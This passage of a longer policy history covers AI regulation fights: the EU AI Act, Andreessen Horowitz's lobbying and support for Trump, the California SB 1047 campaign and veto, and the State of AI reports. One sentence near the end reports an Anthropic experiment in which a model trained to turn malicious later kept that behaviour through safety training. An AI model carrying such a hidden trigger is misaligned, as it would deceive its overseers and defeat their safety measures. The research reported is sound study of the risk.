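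Ng's distinction between a technology and its applications works well for most harms. For example, a hospital that uses a model to read scans knows what its patients need, and the model's developer does not. The distinction works badly for catastrophic misuse, because someone who asks a model for help with a pathogen is using the model directly, and there may be no company in between for regulators to inspect.

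Negotiators reached a deal on the EU's AI Act on 8 December 2023. All developers of general-purpose models would have some transparency duties, which would be lighter for open models. Models trained with more than 10^25 operations would be presumed to pose serious risks, and their developers would also have to test for and reduce those risks, even if the models were open. That threshold was a tenth of the one in Biden's executive order, and GPT-4 probably exceeded it. Mistral had failed to keep general-purpose models out of the law, but none of its models was known to exceed the threshold.

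Within days, Mistral announced a large funding round led by a16z, which also published *Safety in Numbers* (Midha and Mensch, 2023), a conversation about the advantages of open models. General Catalyst, whose chief executive had organised the voluntary commitments, also invested in Mistral. In February 2024 Mistral released its best model without publishing the parameters and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some European lawmakers felt misled, since Mistral had presented itself as an open, independent European alternative to the American companies.

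Those American companies had also lobbied against strict rules. The New York Review of Books reported that technology companies had spent more than €100 million in one year trying to make the Act voluntary, though lobbying totals of that size usually cover every subject a company raises in Brussels. Altman asked the US Senate for licensing in May 2023. That same month he threatened to withdraw OpenAI from Europe if the law was too burdensome, then dropped the threat. So the biggest companies resisted binding rules in Brussels alongside the startups, contrary to what Andreessen's comparison with Prohibition would lead one to expect.

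### The Little Tech Agenda

On 5 July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) named this lobbying and broadened its purpose in *The Little Tech Agenda*. They called bad government policy the "#1 threat" to startups and declared American technology supremacy a political issue equal to any other. They also repeated the firm's 2023 promise to judge politicians on this issue alone. The agenda covered AI, cryptocurrency and taxes, so agreement with it is weak evidence of anyone's views on AI catastrophe.

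The two partners attacked the Biden administration's proposal to tax unrealised gains, which are increases in the value of assets their owner has not sold. People worth more than $100 million would have paid at least 25% on their income, including these gains. A founder with shares worth $400 million on paper might, in principle, have owed $100 million without selling any. The proposal reduced this threat to startups by letting people whose wealth was mostly hard to sell postpone the tax on those assets, in return for an extra charge. It would still have been a burden for successful founders and venture partners, though very few founders ever become that rich.

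The name "Little Tech" also made the alliances look simpler than they were. Andreessen sat on Meta's board, and Meta gained from the defence of open models. Jai Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal officer, wrote an opinion piece for The Information titled *Protect Open-Source AI From Attacks by Big Tech*. Yet on 1 November 2024 the firm's founders joined Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its president, Brad Smith, in publishing *AI for Startups* (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a policy statement that called for companies "big and small" to work together. Microsoft was the largest investor in OpenAI, which a16z had also backed.

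### Why the founders backed Trump

Eleven days after publishing the agenda, Andreessen and Horowitz said on their podcast that they would support Trump. They gave several reasons, and only one concerned AI.

Of the reasons Andreessen and Horowitz gave, AI was the closest to the argument over risk. They objected to Biden's order, which the Republican platform promised to repeal. According to The New York Review of Books, Horowitz said that Trump had written the platform's passage himself. Andreessen said on another episode that governments should regulate applications, because regulating the technology meant "regulating math." But the order asked companies for their training plans and the results of weapons-related tests, which are facts about their conduct. Nobody had publicly announced a model above the order's threshold by July 2024, so any harm to startups still lay in the future.

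The dispute over cryptocurrency was older and already costing the firm's companies money. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, was suing several cryptocurrency businesses, and the two founders described themselves as the largest investors in the field. They complained that the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, had refused at least six requests for a meeting. Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, quotes Horowitz as saying they had tried and failed to see Biden, though they had met his chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary. The Republican platform listed cryptocurrency before AI in the same bullet point.

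The third reason was tax. Andreessen called the proposal to tax unrealised gains the final straw, and it would have applied to both men personally. They also complained about antitrust policy, which can deprive venture funds of profitable sales by stopping large companies from buying startups.

The founders had three substantial grievances besides Biden's order on AI. They argued publicly more about startups and China than about the probability of disaster. Trump told them that AI was "very scary" but that America had to win. The founders also differed in how far they backed Trump. Horowitz told staff in October that he and his wife would donate to groups supporting Kamala Harris, a longtime friend.

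Masnick argued in June 2026 that Trump had turned against AI companies and that the founders had wanted access to power all along. Trump did issue an order that year that assigned some of the same tasks as Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but it relied on voluntary oversight and did not require licensing. The podcast supports the point about access, because the founders spent so long talking about who had refused to see them. But Trump's later policy can't show what the founders believed in 2024, when he was promising to repeal the rules they disliked.

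### What the lobbying cost

American law requires organisations that lobby the federal government to report their spending each quarter. Their disclosures give approximately these annual totals:

| Organisation | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | $1 million | $1.8 million |
| OpenAI | $0.3 million | $1.8 million |
| Anthropic | $0.3 million | $0.7 million |
| Meta | $19 million | $24 million |

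The filings list the subjects lobbied on but not the amount spent on each, so the split of a16z's total between AI and cryptocurrency is unknown. They also leave out spending on essays, open letters, podcasts and submissions to foreign governments. OpenAI's spending grew about sixfold or sevenfold in a year, which supports a16z's warning that the labs were gaining influence over the rules. Meta spent more than ten times as much as a16z in both years, and the two wanted much the same thing on open models.

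Campaign money is a better guide to a16z's priorities. The firm gave more than $40 million for the 2024 elections to Fairshake, a political group that supported pro-cryptocurrency candidates. It had no comparable fund for AI until 2025. Its most intense fight over AI in 2024 was in California, whose state accounts do not include federal lobbying or campaign spending.

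## The campaign over California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published the outline of an AI safety bill in September 2023 and introduced it as Senate Bill 1047 on 7 February 2024. The bill would have required the developers of the largest models, whom Biden's order had asked for reports, to take precautions against catastrophe, and would have let the state sue them if they failed to. Its sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the statement on extinction; Encode Justice, a youth movement; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group. The bill also proposed a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

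### The bill in February and in August

The first version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order. It also covered any model likely to perform about as well as such a model on common benchmarks, however little it had cost to train.

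Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out a "hazardous capability," meaning that the model would make certain disasters much easier to cause. The bill listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that caused mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage, and equal damage by a model that committed crimes on its own. The list covered both misuse and a form of loss of control. A developer that could rule these out had to certify this, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. Otherwise, it had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, follow a written safety protocol, and test the model after training. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

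California's attorney general would enforce the law. A court could fine a developer up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding wages, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. It could also order the developer to delete the model. One clause protected startups directly by requiring labs that sold access to a covered model to publish uniform prices and not discriminate between customers. That clause was gone by August.

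The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed on 28 and 29 August, covered fewer models. It covered a new model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. Fine-tuning (training an existing model further on more data) created a new covered model only if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

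Developers of covered models had to take "reasonable care" to prevent the listed disasters. They also had to publish an edited copy of their safety protocol, report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. Employees who reported dangers gained legal protection. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models replaced the Frontier Model Division, and the perjury clause was removed. The maximum fines were still 10% and 30%, but they were now based only on computing cost and applied only to violations that harmed people or property or created an imminent threat to public safety. For other violations, the attorney general could ask a court to order the developer to comply.

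### Three developers under both versions

Three invented developers show what changed. Suppose that computing costs $1 million for every 10^24 operations, so that 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million.

| Developer | February version | August version |
|---|---|---|
| A startup trains a model for $5 million | Outside the bill, unless the model performs like one trained with 10^26 operations | Outside the bill |
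| A startup spends $12 million fine-tuning a lab's covered model | The lab keeps the main duties | The lab keeps the main duties, unless the work takes 3 × 10^25 operations |
| A lab spends $150 million training a model | Inside the bill | Inside the bill |

The first startup can buy about 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the threshold. The February version of the bill could still have covered its model, because better training methods might one day let a $5 million model match the best models of 2024. The August version no longer covered models on that basis.

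The second startup's fine-tuning budget exceeds the $10 million threshold but buys only 1.2 × 10^25 operations, too few to meet the computing threshold. It would take on the lab's duties only if it met both, which would happen if computing prices fell by 60%. The February version of the bill applied the main duties only to original models, so no amount of fine-tuning would have transferred them.

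A lab that bought 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train a model would have met both the compute and cost thresholds in the August version of the bill. It could have been fined up to $15 million for a first violation that hurt someone and up to $45 million for a later one, in addition to any damages. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million but is thought to have used far fewer than 10^26 operations, so the August version would not have covered it.

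### The campaign from May to August

For months, few investors talked about the bill. According to the episode list for the podcast *All-In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks & Friedberg*, the hosts spent about twenty minutes in April on a federal bill about AI companies disclosing the copyrighted work they trained on. The early May episode was an interview with Sheryl Sandberg, the former Meta executive, with no segment listed on SB 1047. The next episode, with Sam Altman, included about ten minutes on AI regulation and universal basic income, but the list doesn't name a particular bill. The hosts had argued at length a year earlier over whether government should approve AI models, so the listings suggest that an actual bill in their own state had not yet caught their attention.

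The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. On 6 June, Andreessen Horowitz released a podcast about it, *California's Senate Bill 1047* (Midha and Harris, 2024), which mentioned that a vote in the Assembly, the legislature's other house, was due in August. In the edited transcript that followed, *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha*, Midha, a partner at the firm, said that startups and investors felt "blindsided." But Wiener had published his outline nine months earlier and said that Y Combinator was among the first groups he had approached, though a founder who did not follow state politics could still have missed the outline.

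Y Combinator then organised its own letter, which more than 140 technology companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The signatories argued that people who misuse AI should be held responsible for the misuse, that a fixed computing threshold would soon be out of date, that companies would leave the state, and that the terms were vague enough for judges to interpret however they liked. They said the shutdown requirement could act as a "de facto ban on open-source AI development." They also warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software," as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*.

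Wiener (2024) answered both organisations on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He called the jail claim a "scare tactic" and complained about their letters, podcasts, social media posts and a website. He said that neither had sent the detailed amendments he asked for or proposed another way to reduce the risk of catastrophe. That month Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, reported that Wiener compared the fight to the Jets and the Sharks, the gangs in *West Side Story*. Garry Tan of Y Combinator, shown a list of the bill's supporters with links to effective altruism, some of them funded by Jaan Tallinn, posted "EA just doing EA things." Tan was judging the bill by its supporters' funding, a habit that had spread after FTX collapsed.

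Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, Jai Ramaswamy, replied point by point on 2 August in a letter, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024). The letter made some good legal points and some weak factual ones. The legislature amended the bill twice later that month, addressing several of the letter's complaints. For example, Ramaswamy had objected that anyone could obtain a company's secrets through a public records request, and the final text exempted safety protocols and audit reports from such requests.

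### Whether founders could go to jail

In California, perjury means willfully stating something as true while knowing that it is false. A developer that tested a model honestly and missed a danger would not have committed perjury, so the Y Combinator letter was wrong to say that a mistake could mean jail. Andreessen Horowitz's transcript was more accurate in warning that "misrepresenting" a model's capabilities could lead to jail, but it did not explain that the misrepresentation had to be deliberate. The clause also applied only to companies with covered models, and few founders ran such companies.

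Ramaswamy made a better argument in August, that officers would have to swear to how much harm a model might cause and how likely their precautions were to fail, though nobody can measure either precisely. Their lawyers would advise them to list every imaginable danger, and the state would learn little from the list. Andrew Ng argued in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that unclear duties and the threat of perjury would lead some developers to hire expensive lawyers and others to withhold their best models. An honest guess is not perjury, but founders may fear that a prosecutor would not believe their guess was honest.

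Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) listed the claim that developers could go to jail as one of opponents' four main misrepresentations. It acknowledged the worry that an ambitious prosecutor might bring perjury charges, but noted that such charges are rare and convictions rarer still. In August, the legislature replaced the bill's perjury clause with California's ordinary civil penalties for lying in documents submitted to the government.

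At least one opponent repeated the imprisonment claim after the wording behind it had changed. In August, the National Venture Capital Association, the industry's trade group, listed possible imprisonment among the bill's penalties in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024). The letter also described the fines as a share of development cost "excluding labor cost," which was the February wording. Ramaswamy's letter of 2 August already quoted a newer version based on computing cost, so part of the association's argument addressed an outdated version of the bill.

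### The shutdown requirement and open-weight models

The February bill defined a full shutdown as stopping a model on the computers that a person owned or controlled, so it did not require developers to switch off copies that strangers had downloaded. Opponents said that the shutdown requirement, which they called a "kill switch," would end open-weight AI because developers cannot switch off those copies.

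A June amendment made the wording of the shutdown requirement worse. The requirement now applied to copies and modified versions only if they were "controlled by a developer," but it applied to "a covered model" without that limit. Wiener wrote on 1 July that the amendment had made his intention "crystal clear." Ramaswamy replied that on a plain reading, the requirement applied to every covered model, whoever controlled it. Ramaswamy was right about the wording, and the legislature added the missing limit in August. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, had argued that the requirement would destroy open-source AI. Brookings considered this claim harder to classify than the others because the drafting was unclear when Li made it.

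Ramaswamy's other objections to the switch were weaker. He argued that all developers would have to build it, since nobody knows before training whether a model will be covered. But developers mostly plan the computing for a large training run in advance, and a company with a $5 million budget cannot reach 10^26 operations by accident. He also argued that hackers could use the switch. That would be a serious flaw if developers had to build a hidden off switch into the model, but the bill let them choose the method, and a lab that runs a model on its own servers can cut off access.

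The duty of reasonable care posed a more serious problem for open-weight models. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Brookings cites evidence that a committed person could remove those safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A company that publishes a model's parameters must therefore assume that someone will use the model without its safeguards. If the unprotected model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, a jury might well decide that publishing it was careless.

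*What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, the sponsors' explanation of the bill, said that a developer could publish any covered model after testing it and reasonably concluding that it was safe enough. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047*, from a coalition of free-market groups, nevertheless predicted "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier." Both sides could be right, because open release would have remained lawful while the best models were harmless and become harder as they became dangerous. Whether that is a fault in the bill depends on how likely the danger is, which people arguing about open source usually left out.

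### Which small firms the bill would have reached

Ramaswamy wrote that the $100 million threshold was "largely meaningless" because even young AI startups often spent more than that on training. The evidence was that many had raised more than $100 million. But startups also spend the money they raise on staff and rent, and they divide the rest among several models. A startup could also exceed the cost threshold without reaching 10^26 operations.

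The letter then said that at least three existing models exceeded "this threshold," and predicted that the number would at least triple within a year. It was referring to the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning an already covered model. The letter named Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, and said GPT-4 probably exceeded the threshold too, although outside estimates put it below. None of the three came from a small firm. The threshold for a new model was higher, at 10^26 operations, and Wiener said that no publicly released model had reached it.

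Ramaswamy also predicted that cheaper computing would bring many more startups under the law, but the bill's $100 million minimum would have the opposite effect. If 10^26 operations cost $120 million this year and $60 million two years later, a company that trains the same model later would not be covered. The coalition letter, which also opposed the bill, objected to this effect, calling it "nonsensical" that a competitor could train a similar model six months later without any regulation.

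The coalition had found a real weakness in the bill, because a dangerous model does not become safer when it becomes cheaper. The February version covered cheaper models that performed as well as expensive ones, but it might also have covered startups. Wiener said he added the $100 million minimum partly to protect them. Opponents could attack the February version for reaching small companies and the later one for letting dangerous models through, and legislators could not fully answer both objections with a cost threshold.

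Ramaswamy was right about one detail, the fine-tuning threshold. A June analysis for the California State Assembly shows that it had no minimum cost at the time, so it could have reached smaller firms as computing became cheaper. The legislature added the $10 million minimum in August. But Ramaswamy was wrong to say that anyone who changed a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. Brookings traced this error to a misreading of the bill's definition of a developer.

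The claim that companies would leave California also fails. Wiener said that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based. Ramaswamy replied, correctly, that the bill did not contain the condition about doing business in California. But a law that does not mention location gives a company no obvious reason to move its offices to Texas. Such a law could face a constitutional challenge, as Ramaswamy argued, because courts may strike down state laws that burden interstate trade too heavily.

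Small firms had more reason to worry about the bill's indirect effects. A startup that built on a free open-weight model could lose access to new versions if the lab decided that publishing them was too risky, or lose its service if a court ordered a shutdown. Labs might also raise prices to cover audits. The August version gave startups some protection by voiding contracts in which a developer tried to shift its liability under the bill onto customers.

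### The best case against the bill

The central objection was that the bill would punish developers for failing to meet a standard that nobody could yet describe. A developer had to take reasonable care to avoid an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophe, but researchers disagreed on how to test for such a risk, and auditors had no settled standard to apply. The bill's list of disasters ended with other grave harms of "comparable severity," a category that a company could not check for in advance. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in June that the regulation came too early, and that the industry should first agree on how to match safety measures to a model's abilities.

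The final text also contained what looks like a drafting mistake. The newsletter writer thezvi explains in *Guide to SB 1047* that the original developer would remain responsible for a copy that someone else fine-tuned for less than $10 million. But the definition of a modified copy included fine-tuned versions only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the definition left out the cheap changes that a malicious user would be most likely to make. A court would probably have tried to determine what legislators meant, but a company that wants to know its duties before training a model is entitled to clearer wording.

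Supporters answered that the standard of reasonable care was old. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, explain that ordinary American liability law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care not to harm others. Courts have worked out what that means case by case for centuries. The bill named some of the precautions in advance, whereas without it a company would learn only after a disaster whether its precautions had been good enough.

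That answers part of the objection, but the bill did create new liability. It added a public enforcer, compulsory audits and a ban on certain contracts. In July, Wiener overstated the limits on enforcement when he wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected safety and a catastrophe followed. According to Brookings, the bill at that stage also let the attorney general sue over negligent practices before any harm. The August amendment, which Anthropic had requested, limited this power. Brookings said the amended bill allowed lawsuits only when critical harm was imminent or had happened. That was also an overstatement, since the final text still let the attorney general ask for a court order when critical harm was neither imminent nor had happened.

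Some opponents also argued that governments should regulate uses of AI, not the models themselves. Daniel Jeffries, who ran the startup Kentaurus AI, told Fortune that practical laws would deal with autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and cloned voices used in scams. Ramaswamy noted that federal law already banned biological weapons and large cyberattacks. Regulating uses works for most products but, as in the argument over the EU's AI Act, not when a terrorist asks a model directly for help with a pathogen. Preventing that attack means acting through the developer, the suppliers of genetic material or the police.

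Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, raised a constitutional concern in a discussion for Lawfare, a legal publication. He called the bill "an effort to legislate on behalf of all Americans," because the largest labs would have to follow California's rules everywhere. Each state could write its own law, and startups would find it harder than Google would to follow them all. But Congress had not passed a law of its own. Dan Hendrycks wanted a statute because a later president could cancel Biden's executive order on AI, which Donald Trump did in January 2025.

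The objections that still applied after the August amendments were about the bill's timing, its vagueness and who should regulate AI. They are reasonable grounds for voting against the bill, and none requires believing that AI catastrophe is impossible. The public campaign relied much more on warnings about jail and the kill switch.

### Who stood where

Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to AI safety, published an account of the fight based on anonymous supporters of the bill. Its list of the main companies and investors, together with reports and letters from that summer, gives this line-up:

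| Company or investor | Position | Main interest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Against | Trained models near the threshold |
| Google | Against | Trained models near the threshold |
| Meta | Against | Also published its models' parameters |
| Anthropic | Doubtful in June, favourable after the August amendments | Trained models near the threshold |
| Elon Musk and xAI | For | Owned a lab that competed with OpenAI |
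| Andreessen Horowitz | Against | Had invested in nearly 100 AI companies |
| Y Combinator | Against | Backed many very young startups |
| Ron Conway and Reid Hoffman | Against | Had invested in AI companies |

Google warned legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and Meta said it would deter innovation, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, and Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun opposed it.

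Marc Andreessen had predicted that established companies would welcome AI regulation and use it to shut out competitors. Three of the largest AI companies fought SB 1047, which counts against the simple version of that prediction. Astral Codex Ten said it knew of no opponent who had changed their mind as a result. Altman had asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, but OpenAI opposed this weaker bill a year later, as it had resisted strict rules in Europe.

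Anthropic comes closest to the pattern Andreessen described, because it was a leading lab that obtained changes to the bill and then favoured it. But the main change it requested weakened the bill for every covered developer, including its largest competitors. A company trying to use the bill against rivals would have wanted it to cover startups, and the August version excluded almost all of them. Musk's support could have been partly commercial, since any delay at OpenAI might help xAI. But xAI would have had the same duties once it trained models above the threshold, and Musk had been warning about AI for a decade.

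Regulatory capture could still have come later, since officials would have updated the computing threshold every year and large companies would have sent lawyers to every consultation. The legislature had anticipated some of this. Board members could not hold a financial interest in a company the board regulated, one seat was for someone from the open-source community, and officials could not lower the $100 million minimum because it was in the statute.

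Hoffman and Musk helped fund OpenAI in 2015, when one of its aims was to guard against dangerous AI. In 2024 Musk supported SB 1047, which had a similar aim, and Hoffman opposed it. Hoffman's opposition alone doesn't show whether he had changed his mind about the danger or shared Musk's fear but thought this was a bad law. Signing Y Combinator's letter doesn't show what founders thought about the danger either, since the letter criticised the bill's methods and endorsed the "safe and ethical development" of AI.

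Most investors opposed the bill, but the public supported it. Astral Codex Ten accuses opponents of commissioning a poll with loaded questions. Supporters and opponents then agreed on fairer wording, and in the resulting poll 62% of Californians favoured the bill and 25% opposed it. Few respondents can have known the details, so the result is better evidence of a general wish for AI regulation than of the bill's merits.

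### The veto and the law of 2025

The legislature passed the bill by about three to one in each house. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, one day before his deadline. His main stated reason was that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

That was close to the opposite of what most investors had argued. The blog Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone held Newsom's view. This was too dismissive, because Biden's order had set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and the system that proposed 40,000 candidate chemical weapons in 2022 was small and specialised. But this was a reason to add a similar rule, and Newsom's veto left both large and small models without one. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing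 Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener's office said that the veto message criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the governor's office had not raised these criticisms while legislators could still act on them.

Supporters of the bill suspected that Newsom had vetoed it because of his donors. Conway, an investor who reportedly lobbied against the bill, had given $200,000 to help Newsom fight the 2021 recall election. On the day of the veto, Newsom also named Fei-Fei Li, whose startup Andreessen Horowitz had invested in, as an adviser on AI rules. Opponents clearly had access to the governor, but this doesn't establish what persuaded him. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, had also opposed the bill. Even Astral Codex Ten, which called Andreessen Horowitz's campaign dishonest, described the firm as only one of several important opponents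 and perhaps not the most influential.

In December, Martin Casado, the Andreessen Horowitz partner who had been one of the bill's loudest critics, said he was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate on regulation (Brice, 2024, *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*). In September 2025, Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53. A Lawfare podcast discussed it in light of the lessons Wiener had learned from the veto. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It does not require a shutdown capability or annual outside audits, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation.

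## What an annual investor report and the business press show year by year

A report that comes out every October is a better guide to how attention to catastrophic AI risk changed than open letters, essays and lobbying campaigns, which come in bursts. Nathan Benaich, whose venture firm Air Street Capital invests in AI companies, has published the *State of AI Report*, a long set of slides, every year since 2018, with Ian Hogarth as co-author until 2022. News coverage is harder to date, but researchers have measured parts of it.

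### Five editions, 2020 to 2024

Benaich and Hogarth's 2020 edition had the same five sections as the previous two, according to the State of AI website, and none was about safety.

| Edition | Authors | Sections | On safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2020 | Benaich and Hogarth | Research, Talent, Industry, Politics, Predictions | No safety section |
| 12 October 2021 | Benaich and Hogarth | Research, Talent, Industry, Politics, Predictions | Five slides under Politics, with a count of fewer than 100 alignment researchers |
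| 11 October 2022 | Benaich and Hogarth | Research, Industry, Politics, Safety, Predictions | First safety section, with an estimate of 300 researchers |
| 12 October 2023 | Benaich | Research, Industry, Politics, Safety, Predictions | The debate had "exploded into the mainstream" |
| 10 October 2024 | Benaich | Research, Industry, Politics, Safety, Predictions | The discourse on existential risk had "cooled off" |

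The 2020 State of AI addressed harm in a slide on Timnit Gebru, who studied AI ethics at Google. The Politics section of the 2021 edition opened with her departure from the company after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. The five safety slides came next. One summarised a forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, whose median date for AI as consequential as the industrial revolution was 2052. Another reported a survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, in which 68% wanted safety research to have a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. Benaich and Hogarth also counted fewer than 100 alignment researchers at seven leading organisations.

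A year later the two investors gave the subject twelve slides and its own section. They quoted Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines eventually "to take control," and cited a survey in which nearly 40% of natural language processing researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war. Their report gave the venture industry a free introduction to the risk seven weeks before the release of ChatGPT. Sequoia Capital's essay on generative AI, published a few weeks before the report, did not mention catastrophe.

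The new section seems more likely to reflect the authors' own interest in safety than a sudden change among scientists. In the 2022 edition's survey of machine-learning researchers, 69% wanted safety to have more priority, almost the same share as in the survey reported a year before, although the two surveys covered different people. The authors also thanked Nitarshan Rajkumar, a doctoral student at Cambridge, for help "particularly on AI Safety."

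The growth in the number of researchers is less certain than it looks. Introducing *State of AI Report 2022*, Benaich and Hogarth (2022) wrote that large AI labs had about 300 safety researchers, up from fewer than 100 a year earlier. But the 2021 figure was their own count of alignment researchers at seven organisations. The 2022 figure came from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and the report's slides applied it to everyone working full-time on AI safety, not only those at large labs. New research groups were starting up, so some growth is likely, but much of the threefold rise may come from counting more kinds of people in more places.

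### How the $100 million forecast came true

Each edition ends with forecasts for the next twelve months, which the following edition grades. In October 2022, Benaich and Hogarth forecast that investors would put more than $100 million into "dedicated AI Alignment organisations" as more people became aware of the risk. The 2023 State of AI graded this a "YES," citing only that Anthropic had raised up to $4 billion that September.

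The grade depends on whether Anthropic was a dedicated alignment organisation. It did a good deal of alignment research, but it also trained some of the most capable models of the day and sold access to them. Benaich and Hogarth had already counted Anthropic's fundraising as safety money in 2022, so the grade was at least consistent with their earlier practice. But counting Anthropic made the forecast very easy to meet. In April 2022, half a year before they published it, Anthropic raised $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, and one more round about a sixth as large would reach the threshold.

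The answer is much less clear on a stricter definition. The 2022 slides called Connor Leahy's company Conjecture the first well-funded startup devoted purely to alignment, but described its funding only as "millions." Hogarth, one of the forecasters, also stood to gain from Anthropic, the company that made the forecast come true. He properly disclosed his personal investment in the 2022 edition, and Benaich graded the forecast after Hogarth had left.

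The other forecast about safety failed. Benaich and Hogarth had expected an elected politician in Britain, the United States or the European Union to back regulating AGI labs like laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Benaich found that calls for regulation had grown but that nobody in office had backed this model. Senator Richard Blumenthal had come close in June 2023 when he asked for a licensing commission, but his model was the drug regulator. Benaich and Hogarth had based their $100 million forecast on more people becoming aware of the risk, and that expectation proved more accurate than the sum.

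### A change of author in 2023

Hogarth, who had published the "God-like AI" essay that April, stepped back from the 2023 edition to chair the British government's AI taskforce. Benaich (2023) wrote in *State of AI Report 2023* that the safety debate had "exploded into the mainstream" and had hidden deep divisions among AI researchers. Rajkumar was no longer listed as a contributor. New contributors included Alex Chalmers of Air Street Capital, who had previously advised technology companies, including AI labs, at a consultancy.

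Some of the differences between the editions may come from changes in how the report covered AI safety. The 2022 slides defined the field as concerned with "catastrophic risks." The 2023 definition covered risks from "minor to catastrophic," so the section now included a chatbot's rudeness. In 2023 Benaich also added a slide for people who rejected the idea of catastrophic AI risk. It included Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis and the view of Joelle Pineau, a senior researcher at Meta, that talk of existential risk was "unhinged." Benaich advised readers to take safety researchers' list of catastrophic risks "with a grain of salt."

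But Andreessen and Pineau had also spoken up that year, and Hogarth might well have quoted them too. The report's authorship changed at the same time as the events it covered, so the slides alone cannot separate the two effects. Comparing editions by the same authors avoids this problem. Benaich and Hogarth moved safety from a small part of the Politics section to its own section between 2021 and 2022, and Benaich's wording went from "exploded" in 2023 to "cooled off" in 2024.

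Benaich may have changed his mind, though, and he was taking part in the argument he described. In February 2024 his firm's publication welcomed a House of Lords report as a rejection of "the safety panic." His firm also made money from AI companies, and in 2023 he credited generative AI with rescuing venture capital from a slump by attracting more than $18 billion.

### What "cooled off" meant

Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report 2024* (Benaich, 2024) dated the cooling in talk of existential risk mainly to the period after the "abortive coup at OpenAI." One slide, about the companies that train the most capable models, captioned 2023 "AI is dangerous" and 2024 "Plz use my app." The chief executives of these companies toured the world and testified to legislators about existential risk in 2023, and a year later they were competing to get consumers to use their products.

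That is a change in what the labs talked about, which doesn't show that investors changed what they did. In the same note that said the discourse had cooled, Benaich wrote that California's proposed AI law had "fuelled a civil war in the community." Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator fought hardest over catastrophic risk in the summer of 2024, but they argued about jail, open-source software and startups, and seldom about whether AI could kill everyone. People could therefore argue less about extinction while investors campaigned harder against rules meant to prevent it.

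The volume of safety research did not fall either. According to Air Street Press' *Vibe shifts*, the 2024 edition had the longest section on safety research in the series so far, even though the mood had cooled. *Vibe shifts* attributes the cooling largely to commercial and political pressure. The section covered the new government safety institutes in Britain, the United States, Japan and Canada, and an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a model to turn malicious at a later date and found that the behaviour persisted through safety training.

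Benaich's starting date for the backlash is also too late. On a 2024 slide, he writes that the struggle at OpenAI in November 2023 "marks the start of an existential risk backlash." But Andreessen had published *Why AI Will Save the World* more than five months earlier, and Benaich's own slide on the sceptics came out five weeks before the struggle. The struggle may have enlarged a backlash that had already begun. Benaich's report comes out once a year, so it can only place the surge between October 2022 and October 2023, and the decline in the following year.

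### Counting the news

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from the most visited free English-language news sites. The articles covered the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch, roughly June 2022 to the end of May 2023. They analysed more than 49,000 sentences using frame semantics, which classifies a sentence by the situation it describes. "AI threatens jobs," for example, describes a danger, with a source and a victim. They found that media attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months after the launch, from what was already a historic high.

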